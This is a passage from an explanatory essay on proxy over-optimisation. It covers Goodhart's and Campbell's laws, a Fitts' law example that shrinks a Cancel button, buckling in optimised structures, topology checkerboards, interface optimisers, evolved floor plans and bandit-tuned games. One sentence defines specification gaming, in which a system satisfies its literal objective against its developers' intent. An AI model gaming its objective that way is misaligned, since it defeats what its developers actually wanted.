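# Proxy over-optimisation in automated design: why the best-scoring output can be a bad design

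## What it means to let a program optimise a design

Designers in many fields hand part of their work to a program that searches for good designs. Engineers do this for brackets and bridges, interface researchers for screen layouts, and chemists for molecules. The program tries to improve a number, such as the weight of a bracket, the predicted time to finish a task on a phone, or the minutes people spend playing a game. This number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. The intended goal is whatever the people who commissioned the design want from it, including wishes they never wrote down.

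Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a proxy score after further gains have stopped helping the intended goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a metric used so heavily that more optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". The resulting design has an excellent score but looks wrong or works badly.

Optimisation can still be a good way to design things, including user interfaces. In *User Interface Design with Combinatorial Optimization*, Oulasvirta (2017) observed that optimisation had already transformed almost every field of engineering design, and asked why user interfaces should be different. In *Grounding GUI Design in Computational Psychology* (Wang, Romero Davila and colleagues, 2026), raters preferred the optimiser's screen layouts both to random layouts and to layouts built from a few simple rules. The question is when and why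 a better score stops meaning a better design.

### The parts of a layout optimiser

Suppose a touchscreen dialog box has two buttons, Save and Cancel, side by side in a strip 100 mm wide, and a team wants a program to decide how wide each button should be. The design space is the set of all designs the program may produce, which here is every way of dividing the 100 mm in two. A constraint is a rule that a design must obey whatever its score. Here the two widths must add up to 100 mm, and the team could add other rules, such as a minimum width for each button. The objective function is the formula that gives each division its score. The optimiser is any procedure that searches for the division with the best score, and school calculus is enough for a problem this small.

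Working systems have the same parts on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues wrote theirs in answer set programming, in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for one. The designer lists the elements (a logo, a title) and the proportions of the canvas, for instance 16 units by 9. One rule makes the solver pick exactly one horizontal position for each element, and similar rules cover vertical position, width and height. If every position and size on that grid is allowed, a single element can occupy any of 20,736 rectangles, and three elements can be combined in about nine trillion ways. Another rule excludes layouts in which elements overlap. The solver then searches the remaining layouts for ones that do well on objectives such as grid alignment, compactness, visual balance and efficient pointing.

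Nobody can test nine trillion layouts on users, so Oulasvirta uses models of human perception, behaviour and experience to predict how people would respond to a layout that no one has seen. A later survey, *Combinatorial Optimization of Graphical User Interface Designs* (Oulasvirta, Dayama and colleagues, 2020), reviews the formulas that researchers have built for this. Each formula is a proxy, some for how well users perform and some for what the experience is like. Wang and colleagues don't offer their tool as a replacement for expert intuition, which they think rests on years of tacit knowledge about design. An optimiser can use only the part of that knowledge that somebody has turned into a rule or a score.

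### Fitts' law and the shrinking Cancel button

For its score, the team turns to Fitts' law, the standard formula for how long it takes to hit a target. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts had 16 people tap back and forth between two plates with a stylus, as quickly as they could, and varied the width of the plates and the distance between them. Far and narrow plates took longer, and they did so in a strikingly regular way. The formula, in the form that many researchers now prefer, is

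T = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

where T is the average time, D the distance to the target and W the target's width. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device, and researchers get them by fitting a line to measured times. The logarithm expresses the difficulty of the movement in bits. Halving the width of a target adds at most one bit.

The "+ 1" is a later refinement. MacKenzie (2018) explains in *Fitts' Law* that it brings the formula closer to the communication-channel theorem Fitts borrowed the idea from, and that it keeps the difficulty from going below zero for very near targets. With this version, and with target widths adjusted for how often people missed, a straight line accounts for nearly 99% of the variation in Fitts's stylus data, which is about as good a fit as behavioural formulas achieve.

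Now suppose the usage log shows that 99% of taps go to Save and 1% to Cancel, and that the finger always starts 100 mm away from the button it wants. The constants a and b are the same for both buttons, so the layout with the lowest average time is also the layout with the lowest average log term. Write S and C for the two widths in millimetres, with S + C = 100. The objective function to minimise is then

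0.99 log₂(100/S + 1) + 0.01 log₂(100/C + 1)

When both buttons are 50 mm wide, both logarithms equal log₂ 3 and the average is 1.585 bits. Moving a millimetre from Cancel to Save makes Save a little quicker to hit and Cancel a little slower. This lowers the average as long as the gain on Save, weighted at 99%, exceeds the loss on Cancel, weighted at 1%. Setting the derivative of the average to zero gives 99C(C + 100) = S(S + 100). Substituting S = 100 − C gives 98C² + 10,200C − 20,000 = 0, and the positive root is C ≈ 1.93. By this measure, the best Cancel button is about 1.9 mm wide.

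| Width of Cancel | Log term for Save | Log term for Cancel | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| 20 mm | 1.170 | 2.585 | 1.184 |
| 10 mm | 1.078 | 3.459 | 1.102 |
| 5 mm | 1.037 | 4.392 | 1.071 |
| 1.9 mm | 1.014 | 5.726 | 1.061 |
| 1 mm | 1.007 | 6.658 | 1.064 |

Shrinking the Cancel button to 10 mm achieves 92% of the total improvement. People in Fitts's experiment managed about 10 bits per second, and at that rate the whole saving, from equal buttons to the optimum, is around a twentieth of a second per tap. Shrinking the button further, from 10 mm to 1.9 mm, saves about four thousandths of a second. A designer would probably consider that negligible, but the optimiser keeps shrinking the button as long as the average time falls.

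The arithmetic is correct, the usage figures may well be accurate, and Save is faster to hit, but the formula gives no weight to being able to hit Cancel when it matters. Someone who realises they are about to overwrite a file has to hit a 2 mm Cancel button at the end of the strip, and if they miss on the inner side, they hit Save.

A designer who saw this result would add a constraint, perhaps a minimum of 10 mm for Cancel. The optimiser would then return exactly 10 mm, with an average of 1.102 bits, and hardly any user would notice the lost time. The fix is easy once somebody thinks of the rule. Almost anyone would think of it for a dialog box with two buttons, but it's much less clear that they would think of every such rule for a screen with nine trillion possible arrangements.

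### Why a top score can belong to a bad design

The most obvious fault in the two-button layout is that the objective omits something people want. It counts every tap equally, even one that rescues a file. If each Cancel tap counted twenty times, the best width would be about 23 mm instead of 1.9 mm. But the usage log can't supply that weight, which is a judgement about how much being able to cancel is worth. More data wouldn't help, since even a perfect record of every tap by every user would lead to the same 1.9 mm.

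People seem to be bad at listing everything they want from a design at the start. In *Designing Data-Informed Intelligent Systems to Create Positive Impact*, Lomas, Patel and Forlizzi (2021) describe having an algorithm adjust an educational game. They report that they noticed some of their own goals, such as an attractive look, only when they experienced a version that violated them.

The scorer can also be wrong about unusual designs, and it probably is about the 1.9 mm button. The narrowest plate in Fitts's experiment was a quarter of an inch (6.35 mm) wide, and people tapped it with a stylus. At 10 bits per second, the formula predicts that hitting the tiny Cancel button takes only about 0.4 seconds longer than hitting a 50 mm one. But MacKenzie notes that Fitts' law assumes a small, steady miss rate of about 4%, and calls this assumption "arguably vital". A fingertip is several times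 wider than 1.9 mm, so people are unlikely to hit the button 96 times out of 100 at anything like the predicted speed. Counting missed taps and second attempts would probably make the true average time a good deal worse than the score.

Errors like this are easy to overlook, because a formula can pass every check on ordinary layouts and still fail on the one the optimiser returns, which has no reason to be ordinary. The same worry applies to a learned scorer, a model trained on data to predict how good a design is, because its predictions are most trustworthy for designs that resemble its training examples. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) uses basketball as an example. Height and coordination both help, but extremely tall people tend to be clumsier than the merely tall, so a relationship between height and ability that holds over the normal range is misleading at the far end.

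Luck can also make the wrong design score best, even when the objective omits nothing and the scorer is right on average. Suppose the team stops using the formula and times real users on 20 layouts that are all equally fast, and each measured average has a random error of typically 20 milliseconds. The layout that comes first will look, on average, about 37 milliseconds faster than it really is, because a favourable error makes a layout more likely to come first. With 1,000 layouts, the overestimate grows to about 65 milliseconds, more than the entire saving in the worked example. Optimisation pressure is a general term for how hard an optimiser pushes the proxy. One form of it is the number of designs the optimiser compares before keeping the best, and here more pressure means a larger error in the winner's favour.

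If the errors are about the same size for every layout, the main harm is that the winner is not as good as its score suggests, though it is still as good a choice as any. The problem is worse when some designs have larger errors than others. A layout that only a handful of users tried has a wider spread of possible scores, so it is more likely to land at the very top or the very bottom, and people only look at the top. Manheim uses basketball again to make a related point. Height and skill go together across the population, but among the tallest people, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few.

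It helps to distinguish these faults because fixing one can leave the others in place. Timing the winning layout again with new users would show whether its score was luck. Timing people on real 2 mm buttons would correct the formula, and would probably widen Cancel by a few millimetres, though only as far as the lost seconds justified. Neither test would add the value of a rescued file to the objective.

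### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The suspicion that a measure becomes unreliable when people use it as a target came from economics and social science, before any of these programs existed. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to pick the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. In a first-person account that a banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that governments had chosen as targets.

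Goodhart stated this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first appearance of Goodhart's law. Years later, he called it "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*.

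Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that these regularities need not be flukes. They can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, so that a new policy removes the conditions that made them hold. Luck may also have played a part. If each country chose the measure with the best record, some of those records were probably partly due to luck, and some decline was to be expected even without a new policy, for the same reason that the fastest of 20 layouts disappoints.

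The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin had restated the idea a year earlier as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern was writing about British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that the sentence concerned examination results. Goodhart's original claim was that statistical relationships tend to break down when somebody tries to use them for control. Strathern's version is stronger because it drops the "tend to" and covers measures of any kind.

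Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar law through evaluating social programmes. In a 1976 paper, with earlier versions going back to 1969, he argued that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's, and Manheim's later article agrees that it seems to have. According to Manheim, Campbell was looking at participants who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was looking at a statistical inference that breaks when the rules change.

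Campbell's paper gives many examples of people improving a measure without achieving its purpose. In Texarkana, a school district paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to the questions on the final test. Police forces under pressure to solve more crimes gave burglars lighter sentences for confessing to many old ones, including, very probably, some they had not committed. Soviet factories with a target for total weight made the heaviest items they could, such as the largest nails, while factories with a target for the number of items made the smallest. The nail factory resembles an automated design problem in which the possible nails are the design space, weight is the proxy, and useful nails are the intended goal.

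Lomas and colleagues quote a long passage on achievement tests, followed by the Soviet nails and the American body count in Vietnam, and wrongly credit all of it to Goodhart. The passage is Campbell's, nearly word for word. Campbell also made the suggestion to use several imperfect indicators at once, which they present as Goodhart's advice. He was less sure of it than their summary implies, and in the sentence where he made it, he mentioned that another writer on performance measures doubted it would work.

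The mix-up does not harm their argument, but it blurs a difference that matters for design. The contractors in Texarkana and the managers of the nail factories knew what the target was and changed their behaviour to meet it. Nobody does that in the two-button example. Users tap as they always did, no one stands to gain from a tiny Cancel button, and the score stops reflecting the goal only because the search has reached a layout that no human designer would have drawn. Manheim and Garrabrant's formal variants of Goodhart's law include cases with and without a strategic opponent. AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" when a system satisfies its literal objective in a way its developers did not intend.

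## Optimised structures, screens and floor plans before machine learning

Structural engineers ran into over-optimisation decades before anyone trained a model to score designs. Their proxy was usually a structure's weight, cost or calculated load capacity, and some of the best-scoring designs would work only if built perfectly. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, call this well known and refer readers to books by the British engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt from 1973 and 1984. Thompson and Hunt (1977) also wrote about the subject in *A bifurcation theory for the instabilities of optimization and design*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007), in *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, were still warning of the "danger of naive optimization", and found it ironic that attempts to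 optimise a structure's performance should produce dangerous structures.

### How an optimiser makes failure modes coincide

If you press down on the end of a plastic ruler, it stays straight at first, then suddenly bows sideways at a certain load, although the plastic is nowhere near breaking. This is called buckling, and for a given material, longer and thinner members buckle at lower loads.

A structure with many parts can buckle in more than one shape, and engineers call each shape a mode. Byskov (2004), in *Mode Interaction in Structures*, gives the example of a truss column, in which bracing holds several long struts together. The whole column can bow, or a single strut can bow between two joints while the column stays straight.

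Suppose an engineer calculates that a column will buckle as a whole at 100 kilonewtons and that its individual struts will buckle at 150. By this calculation, the struts' extra strength is wasted, because the column will fail before that strength is needed. An optimiser can make the struts thinner and set them further apart, which weakens each strut but makes the whole column more resistant to bending. It can continue until both kinds of buckling occur at the same load.

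Engineers used to deliberately design structures so that several failures would happen together. In *Optimization of Composite Structures*, a NASA paper from the early 1980s, Stroud describes an older method that assumed such a design was the lightest. For a metal panel with stiffening ribs, the engineer fixed two of the four dimensions by rule of thumb, then found the other two by setting the overall and local buckling loads equal to the load the panel had to carry. Newer optimisers don't need the assumption, but they often arrive at the same kind of design. Triantafyllidis and Peek point out in *On stability and the worst imperfection shape in solids with nearly simultaneous eigenmodes* that raising the lowest buckling load brings it up against the next one, and that the more dimensions there are to adjust, the more buckling modes end up at the same load.

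The flaw in such a design appears only in real columns, which are never perfectly straight. In a slightly bent column, the struts on the inside of the curve carry more than their share of the load. If they were already close to buckling, they start to buckle between their joints. A buckled strut resists compression less well, so the column bends further, which puts still more load on the same struts. Byskov notes that neither mode alone would make a truss column sensitive to imperfections. The sensitivity comes from their interaction and is especially marked when the two modes have the same buckling load.

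The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how to calculate the loss in his doctoral thesis of 1945. For one common type of buckling, his result has the form

P_max = P₀ (1 − S e^(2/3))

where P₀ is the buckling load of the perfect structure, e is the size of the imperfection and S measures how sensitive the structure is. The power of two-thirds is bad news for builders. If a manufacturer makes the imperfection eight times smaller, the loss of strength becomes only four times smaller. A design with a high S therefore can't be rescued by slightly more careful workmanship, and S does not appear anywhere in an objective that considers only P₀.

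### A column designed naively

Kouhia and colleagues work through an example simple enough to follow by hand. A square column of length L and width b is fixed at its foot and carries a weight on top. The designer chooses the width and the material's yield strength, which is the stress at which the material gives way. The cost is the yield strength times the volume. They model the column as a rigid bar on a springy hinge, so a single angle describes how far it leans.

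A naive optimisation checks two limits separately. The column must not crush, so the yield strength times b² must be at least the design load. It must not buckle either, so the buckling load, which in this model is Eb⁴/4L², where E is the stiffness of the material, must also be at least the design load. If both limits equal the design load, the column has no apparent waste.

However, the same material must resist both crushing and bending, so a column loaded to its crushing limit has no strength left to resist bending. The paper's fuller model takes this into account. The first three columns of the table below give the paper's naive designs. The last two come from solving the paper's equilibrium equation for each design, first for a perfectly straight column and then for one that leans by 0.005 radians, or 5 mm for every metre of height.

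| Design load ÷ EL² | Length ÷ width | E ÷ yield strength | Load carried if straight | Load carried if leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 1,600 | 62% of design load | 44% |
| 4.94 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 | 900 | 62% | 47% |
| 25 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 400 | 62% | 50% |

All three columns pass both naive checks, but none can carry its design load, even if perfectly straight. A barely visible lean removes a good part of their remaining capacity, and the most slender column loses the most.

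The example is odd because these columns score no better than sturdier ones on the naive objective. Cost is yield strength times b² times L, and the crushing load is yield strength times b², so every column that just avoids crushing costs the same. A designer could double the cross-section and use a material half as strong for the same money, and the buckling load would be four times as high. Designers end up with the flimsiest of these equal-cost columns because they habitually make the crushing and buckling limits coincide.

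Kouhia and colleagues then add imperfection sensitivity as a second quantity to minimise, and require the column to carry its load with the 0.005-radian lean. The optimum is now always the weakest material allowed, which gives the stockiest column. This column is much safer, but it is another extreme. The model does not penalise the floor space a thick column takes up or its weight, so whoever sets the lower limit on material strength is in effect choosing the design.

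### How much strength real structures lose

Stroud's examples are closer to engineering practice. He had a program design two ribbed panels 76 cm long, one of aluminium and one of graphite fibres in epoxy, to be as light as possible while carrying a given compressive load. The graphite panel buckled in three modes at exactly that load and the aluminium panel in four, with several more modes at loads less than 1% higher. Stroud then found that bowing the panels slightly, by 0.3% of their length or a little over 2 mm, can cut the buckling load by 45%.

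Another of his panels shows how closely an optimiser can fit a design to the one situation it is given. This graphite panel had to carry its load at 111 kelvins below its stress-free temperature, while the structure around it held it flat. The program could vary the angle of the fibres in the panel's skin, and it arrived at 66.2 degrees. At that angle, the cold put the skin slightly in tension, so the ribs carried almost the whole load and the skin could be a tenth of a millimetre thick. Warming the panel by 13 kelvins puts the skin into compression, and warming it by 18 kelvins reduces the buckling load to 20% of the design load.

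The change in temperature hardly affected a similar panel with its fibres fixed at 45 degrees. Stroud adds that a panel with a buckled skin may still carry more load, so the drop to 20% isn't necessarily a collapse. Still, a part that works only within a few degrees of one temperature is unsuitable for an aircraft. The program could not account for this because its specification contained only one temperature.

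These results are calculations, but optimised panels have also been tested physically. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001) crushed five aluminium panels that an optimisation package had designed using standard buckling theory. Interaction between buckling modes played a significant part in the final failure of all five. The tests drew attention to a "violently unstable and unpredictable" kind of collapse, in which the whole panel and its stiffeners buckle together.

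Adding material to an optimised structure can weaken it. Rayneau-Kirkhope, Mao and Farr (2014), in *Imperfections in a 2-dimensional hierarchical structure*, studied frames in which each beam can itself be a smaller frame, with dimensions that put every compressed beam on the point of failure. When they changed the thickness of a single beam near the middle, making it thicker weakened the frame as much as making it thinner. Either change makes one side stiffer than the other, so the frame bends under load, and the bending overloads beams that had no spare strength. They still consider naive optimisation useful for working out how efficient a structure could be in theory.

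An optimised structure can still be better than an unoptimised one. Byskov says the naive design "may still be the best" even after imperfections have weakened it, because a structure that loses a third of a high buckling load can still carry more than one that loses nothing from a low one. Ohsaki and Ikeda's book includes an optimised dome that was less sensitive to imperfections than a non-optimal one, and the book encourages readers to use optimisation with confidence once they have checked for sensitivity.

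The standard remedy is to include the imperfections in the objective. Stroud recommended designing for several conditions at once, including off-design temperatures and slightly bent panels. *Optimization of Imperfection‐Sensitive Structures* (1989) did something similar with random errors of shape. In *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties* (2025), Liu, Xiao and Cirak use a program that generates many slightly misshapen copies of each candidate design and computes the load at which each copy buckles. The objective rewards a high average load and penalises a large standard deviation, which measures the scatter around that average.

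For a small dome of 24 struts, the results with the total amount of material held constant were as follows.

| Design of the dome | Average buckling load | Standard deviation | Average minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All struts equal | 15,761 | 3,232 | 9,298 |
| Optimised for average only | 22,728 | 4,760 | 13,208 |
| Optimised for average and scatter | 17,319 | 3,167 | 10,985 |

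Liu and colleagues call the last design better overall than the starting one because it has a higher average and less scatter. But the design optimised without regard to scatter scores higher in the final column, which subtracts twice the scatter from the average to give a rough buckling load for an unlucky dome. Its buckling load varies more, but around a much higher average. The same is true of their larger dome, which has 156 struts. An engineer presumably cares about the chance that the dome falls down. Scatter is only a proxy for that, and penalising it can remove more strength than it protects. The averages here already include imperfect domes, which probably explains why optimising them did no obvious harm. The model also assumes that individual struts never buckle, so its results couldn't have included the kind of interaction that weakens truss columns.

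### Checkerboards in topology optimisation

In the buckling examples, the calculation is usually right about the perfect structure, and the problems come from imperfections in the built one. A computer simulation can also be wrong about the design exactly as drawn. The best-known case in structural engineering comes from topology optimisation, in which a program determines where in a given region to put material and where to leave holes.

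The program divides the region into a grid of small cells and gives each cell a density, from 0 for empty to 1 for solid. It distributes a limited amount of material to minimise how far the structure gives way under a load. In the 1990s, many of the resulting designs contained patches in which solid and empty cells alternated like a checkerboard. The solid cells in these patches touch only at their corners, so in a real structure almost nothing would hold them together.

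Rahmatalla and Swan (2004), in *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation*, credit the explanation to Díaz and Sigmund, who showed in 1995 that the simulation overestimates the stiffness of checkerboards. The usual method, finite element analysis, calculates how far the corners of each cell move and uses a simple formula to fill in the movement between them. Two solid cells that meet at a corner share that point, so the simulation passes forces through it as if it were a sound joint. The formula also prevents each cell from bending and stretching in all the ways that real material would. Both effects make the pattern look stiffer than it is, so an optimiser set to maximise stiffness will fill the structure with it. The formula is unreliable for a design that nobody would have drawn by hand, as with the 2 mm Cancel button.

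One way to reduce the checkerboard pattern is to simulate deformation more accurately, using finite elements with eight or nine points per cell instead of four. This mostly eliminates the pattern, although mild checkerboards still appeared in some cases, and it takes more computing.

The more popular solution was a filter that averages over neighbouring cells. In one common version, the program replaces each cell's density with a weighted average of the densities within a certain radius before it calculates the stiffness. This turns a checkerboard into an even grey, with every cell at a density of about one half. Many programs also give intermediate densities little stiffness for the material they use. Rahmatalla and Swan, for example, raise the density to the fourth power to get the stiffness, so a half-dense cell uses half the material of a solid one but provides only about 6% of its stiffness.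 The filter therefore removes the checkerboard's false advantage, and the optimiser has no reason to produce it.

The filter keeps the optimiser away from checkerboard designs, on which the simulation is still badly wrong. Rahmatalla and Swan complain that the designer must choose a filter strength for each problem and that the result depends strongly on the choice. A wide filter can blur details that matter, such as the thin tension members in a bridge that suggest where cables should go. Limiting the total length of the edges in the design also prevents checkerboards, but the designer has to choose that limit too.

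Rahmatalla and Swan instead defined the density at the corners of the cells and let it vary smoothly in between, which rules out a cell-by-cell checkerboard. On a coarse grid of 60 by 10 cells, however, the inside of a beam filled up with layers and islands of material that they found "quite difficult to interpret". The layers faded on finer grids, but the beam then filled with ever more slender members. Coarse and fine grids gave nearly the same sensible design only after Rahmatalla and Swan added a limit on edge length.

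### Interfaces computed from formulas

An engineer can measure the load at which a panel collapses, and people broadly agree that a higher load is better. Researchers who began to optimise interfaces in the same way had to combine quantities with no common unit, such as speed and neatness.

AIDE, which Andrew Sears presented in 1995, helped designers arrange the controls in a window. The designer specified how often people go from one control to another. AIDE's efficiency score was based on the lengths of these movements, weighted by frequency, so controls that people use one after the other should end up close together. AIDE also scored how well the controls lined up and how evenly they filled the window. The designer had to judge how much each score should count, and could compare AIDE's layouts with their own.

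SUPPLE, by Krzysztof Gajos and Daniel Weld (2004), produced the interface itself. A developer would specify, for instance, that a user must be able to set a lamp's brightness, without saying whether to use a slider or a menu. In *Using Simulation to Aid the Design and Optimization of Intelligent User Interfaces*, Zhang, Tennekes and colleagues (2021) summarise the method as minimising the effort of navigation, subject to constraints, given a model of the device and a record of what users do. The same functions would therefore get different interfaces on a phone and on a large monitor. The quantity SUPPLE minimised also included an estimate of how awkward each type of control was to use, which needed dozens of numbers that Gajos and Weld at first chose by hand.

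Such weights are hard to choose well. Few designers could say how many extra clicks they would accept to get a slider instead of a drop-down menu, and a weight that gives good results in one window may give silly ones in another. The weights also interact, so correcting one fault in a layout can introduce another elsewhere. In 2005 Gajos and Weld described setting weights by hand as tedious and error-prone, and offered a tool called ARNAULD that worked them out from people's preferences.

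The idea was that people find it easier to compare two interfaces than to put a number on a slider. Suppose the cost of an interface is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f measures one feature, such as the number of clicks or the use of a drop-down menu, and each w is its weight. If somebody prefers interface A to interface B, the weights ought to give A the lower cost. If A has a slider but needs two more clicks, and the interfaces are otherwise the same, the preference implies that the slider is worth more than two clicks to that person. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the program looks for a combination that fits the answers as comfortably as possible.

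This method avoids having to name a number, but it can only adjust the weights of features already in the formula. Someone might reject the layout with the tiny Cancel button because they fear they couldn't stop a mistake. If the formula has no term for that, the program has to attribute the preference to something it does measure, such as button size in general. The next layout might be better, but the inferred reason may not apply to a different window.

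SUPPLE also provides some of the best early evidence that optimising an interface can help people. In 2008 Gajos, Jacob Wobbrock and Weld tested it with eleven people who had motor impairments. One version, SUPPLE++, measured how quickly and accurately each person could point, drag and click, then generated the interface it predicted that person could operate fastest. Participants were 26.4% faster and made 73% fewer errors with the personalised interfaces than with the manufacturers' standard ones. They also strongly preferred the personalised interfaces and found them much less tiring.

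Eleven people is a small sample, but the effects were large, and they were measured as people did tasks rather than predicted by the model that had produced the designs. The optimiser probably did so well for several reasons. The standard interfaces suited a different kind of user, which left a lot of room for improvement. The scorer used each person's own measurements, whereas a general version of Fitts' law might have been badly inaccurate. SUPPLE++ also built its interfaces from ordinary controls, most of which had already been designed to be usable, so it had fewer ways to produce something bizarre than a program that can draw a rectangle of any size.

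Sketchplore, which Kashyap Todi, Daryl Weir and Antti Oulasvirta presented in 2016, dealt with the weights by having the optimiser make suggestions that the designer could ignore. They thought optimisation was a poor fit for sketching because it needs precise objectives and tends to return a single best answer. In their tool, the designer draws a rough layout on a touchscreen while the program infers what the designer is trying to do. It then uses models of how people see and point to suggest both small improvements and radically different layouts. If the weights are poor, the designer only has to glance at a bad suggestion and move on, but a designer who likes all the suggestions might still miss whatever the models leave out.

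### A school without right angles

For *Evolving Floorplans* (2018), Joel Simon took the plan of an elementary school in Maine, kept the list of rooms and the expected flow of people between them, and let an optimiser rearrange everything else. His stated aim was to treat the plan purely as an optimisation problem, "without regard for convention, constructability, etc."

The program was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of designs, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this over many generations. Each plan was a network of rooms with stronger or weaker links between them. To turn the network into a building, the program simulated physical forces that pulled linked rooms together, then drew walls around the room centres to form a mesh of irregular polygons. Finally, it grew hallways along the walls with a method inspired by how ants find paths, and made the busier ones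 wider. Some requirements were explicit, such as that the cafeteria had to be next to the kitchen.

One plan minimised the traffic between classes and the amount of building material. Another also minimised the length of fire escape routes. Both look more like slices of plant tissue than schools, with rounded outlines, tightly packed many-sided rooms and branching hallways. Simon called the results "biological in appearance, intriguing in character and wildly irrational in practice".

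The plans may well be good on the measures they were meant to improve. Children would walk shorter distances and have a shorter way out in a fire. But a builder would have to set out walls at dozens of angles, and a teacher would have to fit desks, shelves and a whiteboard into a room with almost no right angles. Pupils and visitors would probably find their way less easily in curving, branching hallways than in a straight corridor. The original plan met these requirements without anyone having to write them down, because architects rarely draw a school any other way.

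The first objectives also left out daylight. When rooms are packed tightly to save walking and material, many end up in the middle of the building, with no outside wall for a window. Simon added windows to the score, giving classrooms priority over storage rooms, and the program then produced layouts with many interior courtyards. Courtyards do let in light, and an architect might have suggested one too, but the score did not include the extra outside walls to insulate or the drainage and maintenance that each courtyard needs.

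Simon deliberately ignored convention, so the strange plans do not show that the program malfunctioned, and nobody proposed to build them. He later had "very mixed feelings" about the project and thought that ignoring the rules of architecture had also made the results very hard to evaluate. The program could calculate exactly how much walking a plan would save, but there was no comparable figure for how much worse the building would be to teach in.

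## A maths game optimised for playing time, 2012–2016

Joel Simon's program scored its school plans with formulas, because nobody could build every plan and watch children walk through it. Online, a company can show real users several versions of a page or game on the same day and count what they do, so the score doesn't depend on a model that may be wrong about unusual designs. But somebody still has to choose what to count. In experiments published in 2013 and 2016, Derek Lomas and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, counted how much people played an online maths game. An algorithm that maximised this number ended up giving most players a version that looked broken.

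### Online experiments and bandits

The basic method is the A/B test, or online controlled experiment. The software randomly assigns each visitor to version A or version B and records the same numbers for both groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the design. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of six versions of a "Find a home" box on Microsoft's property site. Microsoft earned a fee when visitors clicked through to a partner site, and the winning version raised revenue per user by almost 10%.

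Companies run these tests because designers are poor at predicting what will work. At Microsoft, only a third of the ideas teams tested improved the number they were supposed to.

Kohavi and colleagues call the number used to pick the winner the overall evaluation criterion. It serves as the objective function, but its values come from users' behaviour rather than from a formula. It can be a single quantity, such as revenue per user, or a weighted combination of several.

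A multi-armed bandit moves users towards the better version while evidence is still coming in, whereas an A/B test keeps sending half of them to the worse version until the test ends. The name refers to slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In an interview with Stanford's business school, Mohsen Bayati describes a gambler who faces a row of machines without knowing which pays best, and who has to try several but wants to stick with a good one after finding it.

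There are many rules for striking this balance. A common one, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each version the index

average result + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of users so far and n is the number who got this version. The next user gets whichever version has the highest index. The square root is a bonus for versions that few people have tried, since their true average could still turn out to be high.

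Suppose 40% of players stay for at least a minute with version A of a game, and 60% with version B. The algorithm starts without these rates. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the first 100 players are split evenly between the versions and the observed rates match the true ones throughout.

| Players so far | Players given A | Players given B | Index of A | Index of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
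| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| 206 | 50 | 156 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 870 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Version B has the higher index after 100 players, so the next 106 players all get it. By then B's bonus has shrunk and A's has grown a little, so the next player gets version A. After 1,000 players, about 870 have had version B, and about 574 of the 1,000 have stayed for a minute, compared with 500 under an even split.

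The drawback is that the experimenters learn less about the losing versions. *Trading off rewards and errors in multi-armed bandits* uses data from 34,197 players of Treefrog Treasure, another maths game, to simulate a choice among 64 versions. The UCB algorithm earned the highest reward but estimated and ranked the versions' quality very poorly. A compromise algorithm kept the estimates accurate without giving up much reward.

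Bandits can also mislead people about which version is better. *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* (2019) reports that they produce more false positives than ordinary experiments, especially if the kind of student who takes part changes over time. If keener students arrive while the bandit is assigning more people to one version, that version will look better than it is.

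### Battleship Numberline and its proxy

Lomas's game, Battleship Numberline, gives children practice at judging where a number belongs on a line. In one form, the player sees a ship on a line from, say, 0 to 100 and types the number at its position. In the other, the player sees a number and clicks on the line where a hidden submarine should be. A bomb then falls on the chosen spot. If it hits, there is an explosion and the player gets a gold star. If it misses, it splashes into the water and the game shows a correction. Players can't win or lose, and they can play for as long as they like.

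Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, measured engagement by how long people chose to play, in seconds or in number of estimates. The goal was for children to get better at maths, which is much harder to measure when the players are anonymous and most leave within minutes. Playing time was a sensible substitute because children's estimates had improved significantly after only 20 minutes of play in earlier classroom experiments. The average online session in one of the 2013 experiments lasted about a minute, so there was plenty of room for more practice.

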